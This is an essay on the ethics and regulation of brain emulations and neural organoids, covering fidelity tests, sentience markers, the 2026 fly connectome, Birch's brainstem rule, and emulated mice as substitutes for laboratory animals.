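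The easiest check of accuracy is *prediction* of recordings that the team has held back. But a model can do well without copying any mechanism, as some entries in ZAPBench do. Simeon and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues describe, pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained standard neural networks to predict the next moment of activity, with no explicit model of the worm's biology. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model is an emulation. In the mouse, most of the brain would also have no recordings to compare with the model.

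*Perturbation tests* are harder to pass by imitation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Randi and colleagues, who stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often did not follow the route the wiring predicted, because some neurons also communicate outside their synapses. An inspector could choose pairs at random, have the laboratory stimulate the same neurons in its model, and compare the results. The inspector would need some unpublished results, since a team could fit its model to published data. For a mouse, researchers would have to combine results from many animals and would struggle to reach deep cells.

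The third check, *behaviour in a body*, looks the most convincing and is the easiest to misread. *The digital sphinx* suggests that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's in its worm-fly hybrid. An inspector could routinely run the control that the paper's reviewers wanted, replacing a laboratory's brain model with a random network, retraining the link to the body and seeing whether the behaviour survived. If it did, the behaviour would be no evidence about the brain model.

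The fourth is *inspection of code, data and hardware*. This method suits the sample licence, because a competent programmer could check the licence's conditions before the first run. An inspector could learn from the data files where the connections came from, and compare the connections with published maps. The inspector could also read the code to see whether the program changed the connections and what it exchanged signals with. Inspecting the hardware is much less informative, since a mouse model could run on a handful of chips that look the same whatever they are calculating. A dishonest laboratory might also show the inspector one program and run another, so the inspector would need access to the machines and their logs. Birch complains that AI companies already treat how their systems work as a commercial secret, and a company selling emulations would probably do the same.

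Inspection is the best way to decide whether a team needs a licence, but perturbation tests best reveal whether the team has described its model honestly. Koene criticised the 2008 roadmap for concentrating on structure and neglecting how to work out what each part of the brain does from its incoming and outgoing signals, and an inspector who looked only at wiring would make the same mistake.

### Can an emulation fake the signs of sentience?

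Birch trusts an emulation's behaviour more than a chatbot's words because of what he calls the *gaming problem*. A system games a marker of sentience if it reproduces the marker because people treat it as a sign of sentience, without having the underlying capacity. One of his examples is a robotic patient at Imperial College London that shows a human expression of pain when a trainee doctor presses on it. The expression is evidence only that engineers programmed the robot to respond to pressure.

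Animals do not know what people find convincing, so sentience is the best explanation when an animal shows many different markers of it. Chatbots can game these markers because they have learned from human text how people describe pain, but nobody trains a neuron-by-neuron copy of a mouse on such text. Birch concludes that the gaming problem does not arise for such copies, and that evidence people find compelling in the animal "should be taken at face value" in the emulation.

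This is reasonable if the behaviour follows from the copied wiring, but not if someone has tuned the model to behave like the animal. The sphinx walks like a fly because its makers trained it to match recordings of real flies. With recordings of injured mice, the same method might produce a virtual mouse that limped and guarded its foot but had no circuits for pain. Birch's general principle covers this case, because he would discount a marker that either the system or its designer might have gamed, so he can't exempt every model that its makers call a neuron-by-neuron emulation.

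A regulator cannot simply reject tuned models, because almost every emulation will need some tuning. In Shiu's fly model, the prediction that other taste neurons would suppress feeding is independent evidence, but the response to sugar is not, because the team tuned the model to produce it. A mouse model will probably have far more adjustable numbers. The regulator could require the team to list all the data it used for tuning, and count only markers that were not in that data. It would be a serious warning if a mouse model tuned on walking and vision behaved pessimistically after stress.

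Tuning a model to match the brain activity of mice in pain might reproduce the mechanism of pain as well as its outward signs. A regulator that dismissed the resulting behaviour as gaming might dismiss real suffering.

Licensing would also give laboratories a reason to suppress the markers. A team that wanted to avoid restrictions could tune its emulated mouse until it stopped guarding wounds, or weaken the links between the mouse's brain and body. A regulator who discounts markers that someone may have faked should also give little weight to a missing marker if the team had a motive and the means to remove it.

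### The fly map in video games

Laboratories would be only part of the enforcement problem, as the male fly map showed in 2026. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Janelia and its partners released the data on 8 June and published the finished paper in *Cell* on 3 September. The map covers the brain and nerve cord, with about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. Anyone may copy and adapt it if they give credit, and the full table of connections is only 1.1 gigabytes.

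The paper attracted much more attention than the data had. On 5 September Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a version that controlled a fly in *Minecraft*, according to Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026). A day later the software engineer Alex Wormuth announced that he was training one to play *Doom*. By 7 September another was playing *Super Mario 64*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Within two weeks people had made virtual flies park cars, slice kebabs and publish posts on LinkedIn. The code for at least one of the games was also public, according to TechSpot.

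Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not form a complete loop from sensation to movement. Some relied very little on the wiring because their makers had trained a flexible program on top of it. Under the grid, most of these models would require no more than a notification.

In the *Doom* fly, according to Wormuth's explanation quoted by Gizmodo, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the neurons' activity works the controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells as reinforcement. In living flies, dopamine cells of this group carry punishment signals. If the training changed the fly's own connections, and if a character in a game counts as a body, the model met all three conditions for a licence three days after the paper appeared. It probably felt nothing, since it had shown none of the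 evidence that makes flies sentience candidates, but its maker had deliberately added a punishment signal.

A fidelity rule would also have to deal with people who want to use the fly's wiring without emulating the fly. Popular AI describes an October 2026 preprint in which networks with the male fly's wiring beat rewired versions on two artificial cognitive tasks. The rewired networks kept the same number of connections for each neuron, so the benefit seems to have come from the pattern of wiring. A company might use a mouse map in the same way to build a better AI system. Training would change the measured connections in its model, but under the safer version of the rule the company would still need a licence if it used the whole map.

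It is also unclear who would have had to report the fly models. If the duty fell on whoever first published each model, it would have applied to Smith, Wormuth and dozens of others, most of whom had probably never heard of such a rule. Janelia would have had no duty to report, because it published a map and not a model.

### An openly published mouse map

A mouse map would be harder to use at home, but not by enough to rely on. The images would fill about an exabyte, far more than a hobbyist could store. The table of connections would be much smaller, as a rough calculation shows:

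1. The fly's table takes up 1.1 gigabytes for about 125 million synapses, or roughly 9 bytes per synapse.
2. A mouse brain has about 220 billion synapses, and 220 billion × 9 bytes is about 2 terabytes.

Even if the true figure were several times higher, the table would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Running the model in real time would take several expensive chips, but a hobbyist could run it slowly from disk.

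The main obstacle would be knowledge. As Popular AI points out for the fly, a map does not specify how neurons fire, how connections change or how the model should exchange signals with a body. A hobbyist who guessed these would probably produce noise, or perhaps something confused that might still suffer. The danger would increase sharply once a licensed laboratory published a working mouse model with all its settings, since other people could then run it without understanding it. Regulators should therefore worry more about the release of a working model than of a map.

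Restricting access to the map could still help. HHMI Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome Project Page* offers both online tools for looking up particular connections and files for downloading the whole dataset. A mouse project could open the online tools to everyone but require an application for the full download. Most biologists who study a single circuit would lose little, and the project's staff would know who had a complete copy. Janelia already restricts access to its unfinished zebrafish map, though it does so to control who publishes first rather than for animal welfare.

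Controlled access would make it harder for projects to get outside help with correcting the tracing, and a single leak would defeat the restriction. The restriction would also have to start before publication, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The male fly data had been online for almost three months when the first game appeared, so a regulator who waited for the games would have been too late to control the map.

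## Rules for lab-grown brain tissue as a model for graded limits

Biologists face a similar problem with the small pieces of human brain they can grow from stem cells. The pieces are becoming more complex, and nobody knows at what point one might begin to feel something. Scientists and ethicists have debated limits for this work for years, so legislators might look to that debate for a rule that tightens as a brain model gains parts.

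### What laboratories can grow

A neural organoid is a ball of brain tissue that forms when stem cells organise themselves in a dish of nutrients and growth factors. It is usually about the size of a lentil, according to *Neural organoids*, a May 2026 report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. An organoid has no blood supply, so the cells at its centre starve once it is more than a few millimetres across. Even so, some contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, according to *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference, which brought together scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others in California. The oldest known organoids have lived for five years.

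Many organoids model a single region of the brain. To study how regions work together, researchers join two to four organoids into an assembloid. In one assembloid, stimulating the cortical part made a piece of muscle twitch. Another, from 2025, has four parts and models the pathway that carries touch and pain signals from the body to the cortex.

Some organoids also produce activity like that of a developing brain. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, describes an experiment by Trujillo and colleagues, who grew cortical organoids for ten months and recorded increasingly strong bursts of synchronised firing. The team trained a statistical model to estimate the age of premature babies from their brain waves. When they applied it to organoids more than 25 weeks old, it estimated their ages better than chance. Birch calls the result a wake-up call but adds that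 it does not make an organoid equivalent to a baby's brain.

Researchers have trained simpler cultures to perform tasks. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues built DishBrain, a flat layer of human or mouse neurons grown on electrodes and connected to the video game *Pong*. The electrodes signalled where the ball was, and the neurons' firing moved the paddle. A hit brought predictable stimulation and a miss brought random stimulation, and the cultures got better at returning the ball. The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience", but the team used the word to mean only that the neurons responded adaptively to sensory input. A thermostat comes close to meeting that definition, and Birch advises against using the word this way. In a later experiment, a computer used the activity of organoids to identify which Braille letter a robot had touched, and was right about 61% of the time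 with one organoid and 83% with several.

In September 2026, a team reported in *Nature* that human organoids had grown extensively in the brains of mice and connected with their nervous systems (Montojo 2026, *From Principles to Practice*). The team had genetically altered the mice so that much of the cortex and hippocampus never developed, then transplanted human tissue into the empty space. Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, calls the animals "xenocortical mice".

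### Who reviews this work

The main international guidance comes from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). Its 2021 guidelines divide stem-cell research into work that scientists need only report, work that a specialist committee must review, and work that nobody should do. An organoid in a dish falls into the first group, however complex it is. The 2025 revision instead concerned embryo models, widening the review of these models and banning their use for ectogenesis, which means growing an embryo to term outside the womb (PET's *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models bans ectogenesis*).

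In April 2021, the US National Academies released a report on organoids, cell transplants and chimeras (animals that carry human cells). Heidt's *New report dissects ethics of emerging human brain cell models* describes its scope. The committee saw no reason to treat the organoids of the time differently from other human brain tissue in a dish, but it advised scientists to revisit the question as organoids became more complex. Nobody has a standing duty to do so, because the Academies write such reports only when someone pays for them. In practice, committees at each American institution decide one project at a time.

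In Britain, the Human Tissue Act excludes material that laboratories create outside the body, so no regulator is responsible for organoids. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics considers legislation premature, because organoids lack the complexity that might suggest sentience. It recommends a shared framework for recognising possible sentience candidates, which could trigger a mandatory ethical review. The framework might consider how complex the tissue is, whether it connects to a body or a computer, and whether the experiment aims to reproduce responses to pain.

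British researchers, funders and professional bodies agreed in July 2026 to write practical guidance, according to the British Neuroscience Association (BNA (2026)). By late October they had formed an alliance to write it, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics will lead, according to its *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026). Participants at Asilomar proposed basing review triggers on combinations of size, complexity and function, but did not set any triggers.

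The clearest graded system in force applies when the tissue goes into an animal. The Academy of Medical Sciences proposed three categories in 2011, and the Home Office endorsed them in 2016:

1. Low-risk work needs only the usual animal research licences.
2. Medium-risk work, such as an experiment that might make an animal's brain function in a more "human-like" way, also needs scrutiny by an expert body.
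3. Work that lacks a compelling scientific reason, or raises very strong ethical concerns, should not go ahead for now.

The Academy did not define "human-like", and it wrote the guidance before anyone used the term "neural organoid". Still, the categories show that a regulator can match the level of review to the likely effect on a brain. No equivalent rule yet requires stricter review as an organoid in a dish becomes more complex.

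### Birch's brainstem rule

Birch proposes a specific threshold. He begins with five views about what sentience requires, each of which he thinks has enough evidence to matter for policy.

| What sentience requires | Animals that could be sentient | Role of the brainstem |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits found only in primates | Primates | Switches experience on |
| Mechanisms found only in the mammalian neocortex | Mammals | Switches experience on |
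| The neocortex in mammals, or a structure that does the same job in other animals | Mammals, birds and perhaps others | Switches experience on |
| The midbrain and connected structures, with no need for a cortex | Vertebrates | Its upper part helps to generate experience |
| The midbrain, or a structure that does the same job in other animals | Vertebrates and perhaps insects | Its upper part helps to generate experience |

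Brian Key, who denies that fish feel pain, holds the second view. Barron and Klein, who argue for insect sentience, hold the last. The argument for the rule then runs as follows:

1. On all five views, a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working is not sentient. Doctors rely on this when they remove organs from brain-dead donors.
2. An organoid without a brainstem therefore lacks something that every sentient human has, and it is reasonable to doubt that it feels anything.
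3. An organoid with a working brainstem would meet the conditions that Björn Merker and other midbrain theorists consider sufficient for sentience.
4. Those theorists may be wrong, but their view is a realistic possibility, and a sentience candidate needs only one.
5. An organoid with a working brainstem is therefore a sentience candidate, however small it is.

A brainstem, which includes the midbrain, is "working" if it regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. The cycles are the outward sign of this regulation, so brainstem tissue alone would not be enough. Researchers have already made organoids that combine cerebral, midbrain and hindbrain tissue, but these still lack the long-range connections a brainstem would need to control a cortex. An organoid could also acquire a brainstem by being connected to a mouse's.

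An artificial equivalent of the brainstem would count too. Birch mentions devices that might one day replace a patient's damaged brainstem, and simpler ones that might regulate an organoid much sooner. DishBrain's electrodes would not qualify, because they supplied information about a game and did not control whether the culture was awake.

The theorists agree on less than the rule might suggest, since all five views support the first two steps but only the midbrain views support the third. Key could accept the conclusion without thinking that the organoid felt anything, because calling it a candidate only means that he takes a rival theory seriously.

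### The case for the cortex alone

The main objection is that experience may depend on the cortex alone. If so, the rule could protect a brainstem that feels nothing but not a cortical organoid that suffers. In debates about animals, midbrain theorists usually worry more about fish and insects than cortex theorists do. With organoids, cortex theorists have more cause to worry, because most of the tissue is cortex.

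Birch replies that even these theorists usually give the brainstem a necessary role in humans. He compares the brainstem to a computer's power cable, which the computer needs to run programs even though the cable doesn't run them itself. Neuroscientists have also studied slices of cortex for decades without anyone suggesting that the slices might suffer.

This reply works better for a slice of adult brain than for tissue that has never had a brainstem. A cortex that grows without one might stay active some other way, and Trujillo's organoids did produce organised bursts on their own. The bursts make it risky to treat a missing brainstem as proof of safety, though they do not show that anything was awake. Birch does not treat it as proof, since he offers the rule as a sufficient condition for candidacy and leaves room for other tests.

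Birch cites phantom pain in reply to people who object that tissue without a body cannot be hurt. In phantom pain, the brain produces pain without an injury. An organoid might develop pain pathways that fire unpredictably because they have no normal input. A disembodied emulation could have the same problem.

### The same rule for software

Birch wrote the brainstem rule for living tissue. His clause about artificial equivalents concerns a device attached to that tissue, and does not imply that a brain made entirely of software would count. To apply the rule to emulations, a legislator must also assume that the right computation might be enough for experience. Seth could accept the rule for organoids, which are alive, and reject it for emulations. The rule therefore has less support when applied to software, though Birch's approach requires only that functionalism be a realistic possibility.

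The wording would also have to limit the rule to models of neurons, because a laptop can switch itself between sleep and waking. A programmer could avoid a rule triggered by sleep-wake cycles by keeping an emulated cortex permanently awake, which might make any suffering worse. As with the mouse, the trigger should therefore be any component that keeps the model in a waking state.

A graded rule could require only a notification when a brain model receives fixed random input, as in the Blue Brain model, and a licence when a program adjusts the input in response to the model's activity. An inspector could tell the two cases apart by reading the code.

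The table compares this rule with a list of vertebrate species, assuming the list includes humans and fish larvae and covers parts of brains as well as whole brains.

| Emulation | Needs a licence under the brainstem rule? | Needs a licence under the species list? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole worm or fly | No | No |
| Zebrafish circuit that controls eye movement | No: it does not regulate arousal | Yes |
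| Whole brain of a larval zebrafish | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed mouse or human cortex, with no brainstem or substitute | No | Yes |
| The same cortex, with a program that regulates its waking | Yes | Yes |
| Mouse brainstem alone | Yes | Yes |
| Invented brain with a working brainstem but no animal's wiring | Yes | No |
| Whole mouse, monkey or human brain | Yes | Yes |

The cortex row will trouble anyone who shares Key's view, because the rule would let a laboratory run a detailed emulation of a human cortex without a licence. The power-cable argument is somewhat reassuring, but only as long as no part of the software does the brainstem's job.

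Larval zebrafish have a midbrain and sleep at night, so a faithful emulation of one would count as a sentience candidate under the rule, although Birch leaves the status of living larvae open. A legislator who wanted to treat living and emulated larvae alike would have to protect living larvae more firmly than Birch proposes or exempt the emulations from the rule.

Flies raise the opposite problem because they have no brainstem, yet Birch counts them as sentience candidates on other evidence. They sleep, so a lawyer could argue that whatever regulates their sleep is functionally equivalent to a brainstem. But the same argument might extend the rule to roundworms, which have sleep-like states and only about 300 neurons. It would be simpler to limit the brainstem rule to vertebrate-like brains and write a separate rule for insects.

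### Structure or species?

A structural rule is harder to apply in advance than a species rule because someone has to decide what a component does. A team might not know whether its emulated brainstem works until it runs the model, so it would need the licence before connecting the brainstem.

A structural rule allows more research than a species list, such as work on an emulated visual cortex. It also applies when the species is unclear. The mice of September 2026 have human tissue where much of their cortex would have been, so an emulation of one would have a mouse's brainstem and a partly human cortex. Lawyers could dispute which species entry applied to it, but the brainstem rule would cover it regardless of species.

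The two rules could work together, with a species list determining who has to notify a regulator and the addition of a working brainstem determining who needs a licence.

### Whether a field would stop

Organoid research gives some support for graded review, but almost no evidence about bans. No known organoid has met Birch's test, so the test has not forced any laboratory to abandon one. Existing guidance relies mostly on voluntary compliance, and the working groups at Asilomar generally preferred guidance to binding regulation. Patient advocates there said they did not want research to slow down. One group said, "We don't know how much neural organoid research is being done", so a field could pass a threshold before anyone noticed.

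Stopping would also set back emulation researchers more than organoid researchers. Birch argues that a targeted ban on organoids with brainstems would not be drastic, because scientists could still learn a great deal from simpler ones. His alternative is a licence modelled on those for animal research. But a team that wants to emulate a whole mouse cannot leave out the brainstem.

Embryo research offers a better test. Britain forbids scientists to grow human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, and Birch cites this as a case where society gives up knowledge to avoid even a small risk. For decades the limit had little effect on research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams came close. In 2021 the ISSCR removed the 14-day limit from its list of prohibited work and allowed specialist committees to consider longer experiments, while British law kept the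 limit. The ISSCR had reasons for the change, including what scientists might learn about miscarriage, but it relaxed its rule soon after the rule began to restrict research. Anyone who wants emulation to stop at a particular structure should therefore put the limit in a statute.

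## Emulated laboratory animals: fewer live experiments, and the welfare of the copies

A law that stopped mouse emulation would also rule out a possible substitute for living mice. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, calls a perfect software copy "the ideal lab animal" in *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), but suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may be too painful for its copy.

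### The animals an emulation might spare

British law on animal research follows three principles, known as the three Rs. *Replacement* means using a sound alternative instead of animals. *Reduction* means using the fewest animals needed to answer the research question. *Refinement* means changing the experiment and the animals' housing and care so that the animals suffer as little as possible.

British laboratories carried out 2.54 million procedures on living animals in 2025, the fewest in any year under the 1986 Act, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026). Nearly half of these were done only to create or breed genetically altered animals. The other 1.32 million were experiments, and 56% of them used mice. About 17,000 experiments caused severe suffering.

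The nervous system is the largest field of basic research, with about 170,000 procedures in 2025. That is almost the same as the year before, although the total for all research fell by about 100,000.

The United States has no complete count of laboratory animals, because the Animal Welfare Act leaves out most rats and mice. *Despite Modernization Act FDA Still Requiring Animal Testing*, by the campaign group Species Unite, puts the total at around 25 million animals a year, while a blog post by Griffin (2026) puts it at roughly 111 million.

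### Governments move away from animal tests

In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, said it planned to gradually end the use of animals to test new drugs, beginning with antibody treatments and other biological drugs, as Smith-Craig (2026) reports in *Human-relevant drug testing reaches new throughput milestone*. In 2022 Congress had already abolished a 1938 rule that required companies to test new drugs on animals before trying them on people. A further bill would make the FDA put that change fully into practice. The Senate passed one version in December 2025 and the House passed another in July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *House advances Carter's bipartisan bill to reduce animal testing in drug development* (2026), but both chambers must pass the same text before it can become law. In September the FDA (2026) issued a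 rule clarifying that companies may use non-animal methods for safety tests where appropriate.

NIH matters more for emulation because it funds much of basic neuroscience. In July 2025 it said it would no longer invite proposals for research based only on animals. The Transmitter's *NIH proposal sows concerns over future of animal research, unnecessary costs* reported that this confused neuroscientists. Eight days later NIH explained that scientists could still propose such projects themselves (dates from UCSF's *NIH Funding Announcements to Align with NIH Initiative to Prioritize Human-based Research*). NIH confirmed that some of its funding calls may exclude animals entirely (NIH, 2025). In June 2026 it opened an office to develop and validate alternatives, including computational tools (NIH, 2026).

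The UK government's strategy *Replacing animals in science* (November 2025) goes further in its stated long-term aim, which is to end animal use in all but exceptional circumstances. Experts quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *The long road to replacing animals in pharmaceutical research* warn that a complete phase-out may be impossible. The Starmer government published the strategy but left office in 2026, so its successors will decide how much of it to keep.

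The forced swim test, one of the strategy's targets, shows how emulation could complicate this policy. An experimenter puts a mouse in water too deep to stand in, with no way out. Researchers have used the test as a model of depression. The government will grant no new licences for it, and existing ones will expire by 2028, according to the Alliance for Human Relevant Science (2025). British laboratories reported only 93 such procedures in 2025, and 53 of those were really memory tests in a water maze. But a laboratory with an emulated mouse could run the forced swim test thousands of times in a day. An emulation faithful enough to give useful results might also feel the distress that made the government want to end the test.

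### What a brain without organs can replace

An emulated mouse would suit some experiments much better than others.

| Experiment on living mice | Could an emulated mouse replace it? |
|---|---|
| Silencing a circuit to see how behaviour changes | Often, if the model has passed perturbation tests on similar circuits |
| Learning and memory tasks | Only if the model's connections change realistically with experience |
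| Testing a drug with a known target in the brain | Partly: the model would need that chemistry, and effects on the body would need other tests |
| Testing a new compound for poisonous effects | No: this depends on the liver, kidneys, heart and the chemistry inside cells |
| Research on cancer or the immune system | No |
| Finding out how an unfamiliar type of neuron works | No: modellers need this knowledge to build the emulation |

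Toxicity and other safety tests accounted for about 133,000 British procedures in 2025. Few of them could be done on a brain emulation. Even most tests for damage to the nervous system could not, because a model of spikes and synapses contains none of the molecules that a poison acts on. The strategy lists tests for nervous system damage, cancer and harm to a developing foetus among those that current alternatives cannot reliably replace.

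Even if emulation replaced every procedure in basic research on the nervous system, it would spare only about 13% of the animals that British laboratories experiment on. It could also spare some animals used in applied research on brain disease. The realistic share would be smaller because researchers would want to check surprising results in living mice.

### When the animals spared outnumber the animals used

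Building an emulated mouse would itself harm animals. In a 2013 talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg pointed out that researchers must develop accurate simulations before they can experiment on them, and that this will probably require tests on living animals.

Nobody knows how many. A wiring map might need only one brain, but the recordings would need far more. The International Brain Laboratory used 115 mice to sample activity during a single task, and a hundred surveys of that size would use 11,500. Failed experiments and work on the brain's chemical signals could multiply this several times. The example below therefore assumes that:

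- the project uses either 50,000 or 200,000 mice, beyond those that neuroscientists would have used anyway;
- the finished emulation replaces a fixed share of the 170,000 British procedures a year in basic research on the nervous system;
- researchers use another 1,000 animals a year to check and update it;
- each procedure uses one animal, and all the animals suffer equally.

The emulation breaks even after B ÷ (S − V) years, where B is the number of animals used to build it, S the number it replaces each year and V the number used each year to check it.

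| Share of procedures replaced | Net animals spared a year | Break-even, 50,000 used | Break-even, 200,000 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 71 years | 286 years |
| 5% | 7,500 | 7 years | 27 years |
| 10% | 16,000 | 3 years | 12.5 years |

The emulation would break even much sooner if laboratories around the world used it. But it could increase the use of living mice if cheap simulated experiments produced many new ideas that researchers then had to test in animals.

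### Sandberg's argument from analogy

These figures count the emulation itself as feeling nothing. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of animal emulations uncertain, and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with the living animal. His principle of "assuming the most" is that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, so people should treat it accordingly. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

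1. Pinching a living mouse's tail for no good reason is cruel, because it hurts.
2. A faithful emulation reproduces what a pinch sets off in the mouse's brain.
3. There is no easy way to prove whether those processes hurt when they run in software.
4. Needless care costs some money and some research, whereas needless cruelty could cause a great deal of suffering.
5. People should therefore treat an emulated mouse like a mouse, unless they find evidence that it lacks a mouse's mind.

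In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg gives the emulation's internal electrical activity as an example of such evidence. If it looks nothing like the animal's, the copy is probably poor. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that nothing is conscious, but this would worry him more because it is closer to what a real brain does.

The principle reverses the burden of proof in Birch's condition. Birch would wait for an emulation to show the behaviour that made the animal a sentience candidate, while Sandberg would assume the emulation had the animal's mind until something counted against it. They would probably agree about today's fly model, since its neurons, quite unlike a living fly's, stay silent until stimulated. They could disagree about a mouse model with realistic brain activity but no body, because Sandberg would already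 treat it as a mouse even though it could not show the behaviour Birch requires.

Critics have attacked several of the steps. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum denies that the second is enough. According to Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), Mandelbaum thinks consciousness might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form, so an emulation might have to copy far finer detail than its supporters plan. If he is right, today's plans would produce models without consciousness, but the precaution would be pointless only if he were nearly certain of this.

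A writer for MercatorNet argues that if respect for a being depends on how conscious it is, we end up with suffering software that has enforceable rights, and that this result is absurd, so the premise must be wrong. Readers who already find the result absurd have a reason to reject the premise, but the argument is not evidence that software cannot suffer.

Others complain that Sandberg never defines suffering, and one commenter in the forum thread *Ethics of brain emulation* could not take the paper seriously because of it. The analogy avoids some of this difficulty because it compares the emulation with a mouse, and people protect mice without agreeing on a definition of suffering. But the lack of a definition matters when the emulation differs from the mouse, for example if it had no body or ran a thousand times faster.

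A more practical problem is that the principle, applied strictly, removes most of the welfare case for using emulated animals. If a painful experiment is as bad for the copy as for the mouse, moving it to the copy doesn't reduce the harm. Sandberg's answer is to remove the pain from the software in ways that are impossible in a living animal. Another answer is to weight the copy's suffering by the probability that it can suffer, instead of counting it equally with the mouse's.

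Sandberg hopes for better evidence eventually, and suggests in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that an emulated human could be asked whether it was conscious and in pain. But a faithful copy of a person would say yes whether or not it felt anything, because it would run the same processes that make the original person say yes.

### Conditions that no living mouse faces

Some features of software could make the analogy with animals misleading in either direction. Sandberg himself raises the possibility that software could experience something worse than animal suffering, in which case assuming that an emulation has the same mental properties as the original animal would underestimate the harm.

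Sandberg expects that an emulated brain would not work properly without a body and surroundings. It might settle into something like deep anaesthesia, which would make suffering less likely. But a brain monitors its body, and a brainstem that received no sign of breathing might react as though the mouse were suffocating. A crude body could cause similar trouble if it let the mouse walk but never feel full. Researchers could compare the emulation's activity with recordings from living mice that were anaesthetised, hungry or short of air, then supply the missing signals one at a time and check whether the signs of alarm faded.

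An emulated animal that lacks one sense need not suffer, since many blind animals live well. But designers may provide the senses that matter to people and neglect the others. Virtual worlds offer pictures and sound, while a mouse relies heavily on its nose and whiskers. Sandberg has also warned that existing virtual worlds may be too boring. An experimenter could let the emulated mouse choose between a plain enclosure and a richer one, and watch for the repetitive movements that caged mice often develop. Leaving out the nerves that detect injury should reduce pain, but not fear.

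The first emulations will probably contain many errors. In a wiring map of a fruit fly larva, for example, people checking the software's tracing found signs of missed connections. Linssen and Koene, who cite this map, warn that such gaps could erase or distort memories in an emulation, much as amnesia does. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, Metzinger compares the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had engineered to have mental disabilities. The machines would suffer from their defects, and nobody would represent them on an ethics committee.

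Severe damage might make a model too disorganised to feel anything, while milder damage could leave it confused or in constant pain. Researchers could not tell these cases apart by measuring the model's total activity. They would do better to compare it with living mice known to have similar damage, although no living mouse would match a model with thousands of random errors.

Neuroscientists often destroy or silence part of an animal's brain to learn what it does. In software they could do this without surgery, infection or a painful recovery, and undo it exactly. Whether the lesion caused suffering would depend on its location. Removing a circuit needed for pain should reduce suffering, but removing one that calms fear could increase it. Decades of experiments on living animals would help predict the effects of familiar lesions, but novel changes would be harder to judge. *The Mousing Problem*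 (2026) argues from three experiments on genetically altered mice that different routes to higher intelligence give a brain different emotional traits. If so, a team that improved its emulated mouse's memory could not assume that the mouse still had the emotions of an ordinary one.

A team could stop an emulation after a painful experiment and restore it from a copy saved beforehand. Sandberg calls this a kind of partial death, since the animal loses only what happened after the backup. The restored mouse would be as capable of suffering as before, but it would have no lasting trauma from earlier runs and would not have learned that the pain soon ends, so it would experience every repeat as if it were the first. The number of repeats could be found in the laboratory's logs but not from the mouse's behaviour.

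Running copies of an emulation in parallel doesn't change the probability that each is sentient, but if one can suffer, so can the rest. Philosophers disagree about whether a thousand identical experiences of suffering are a thousand times as bad as one, and *Replication Ethics* (2017) treats the moral weight of several emulations of one brain as an open question. In practice, the copies would diverge as soon as they received different inputs or random noise.

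Identical copies would also have little scientific use. Experimenters use groups of mice partly because mice differ, whereas running one emulation twenty times from the same state with the same inputs would give the same result each time. A laboratory might therefore need only a few runs with different noise. Those runs would not show how other mice would respond, so studies of individual differences would still need living animals or many separate emulations.

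Sandberg suggests that software brains could run a million times faster than ours. Speed should not change whether an emulation can suffer, only how much it can experience in a working day. If a fast brain were connected to a slow robot body, its limbs would seem almost paralysed. Inspectors should therefore measure simulated time and check that the brain and its surroundings run at the same pace.

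### Painkillers, better cages and people who can sue

*The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018) suggests that something like the three Rs might guide research on some digital creatures. Bostrom imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one hears what might be knocking. The other asks whether it was just the wind and proposes to start fumigating because they can't be sure. Bostrom uses the example to argue that uncertainty is a reason to take precautions, especially ones that require little sacrifice.

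Sandberg's best-known precaution is the virtual painkiller. Painkillers given to a living mouse wear off and affect the rest of its body, but a programmer could leave the signals that correspond to pain out of an emulation. This would work well for experiments on vision but not at all for experiments on pain. Programmers would also have to know which signals to leave out. They might block the mouse's reaction to pain but not the feeling, and the emulation would then look comfortable while suffering. To reduce this risk, they could give painkillers to living mice, record how brain activity changes, and check for the same changes in the emulation.

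Improving an animal's environment would cost much less in software than in a laboratory. A team could give its emulated mouse nesting material, hiding places and companions without buying a larger cage, although each companion would be another emulation that might suffer. It would make sense to start every run in simulated sleep, so that the team could find faults in the model before waking the mouse.

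Limits on running time have a precedent in toxicology. Some safety tests once continued until the animals died, and regulators now accept a few that stop at clear signs of poisoning. An emulation could stop much sooner, pausing within milliseconds when activity in circuits linked to pain or panic passed a set level, and a person would then decide whether to resume it. This cut-off would supplement a cap on running time across all copies.

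Chomanski doubts that such rules are enough, because an emulation depends completely on whoever controls its computer. He borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, in which one being is vulnerable to another if it needs something for a good life, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to refuse. An emulated mouse would be in this position with whoever controls its computer, for everything it needs.

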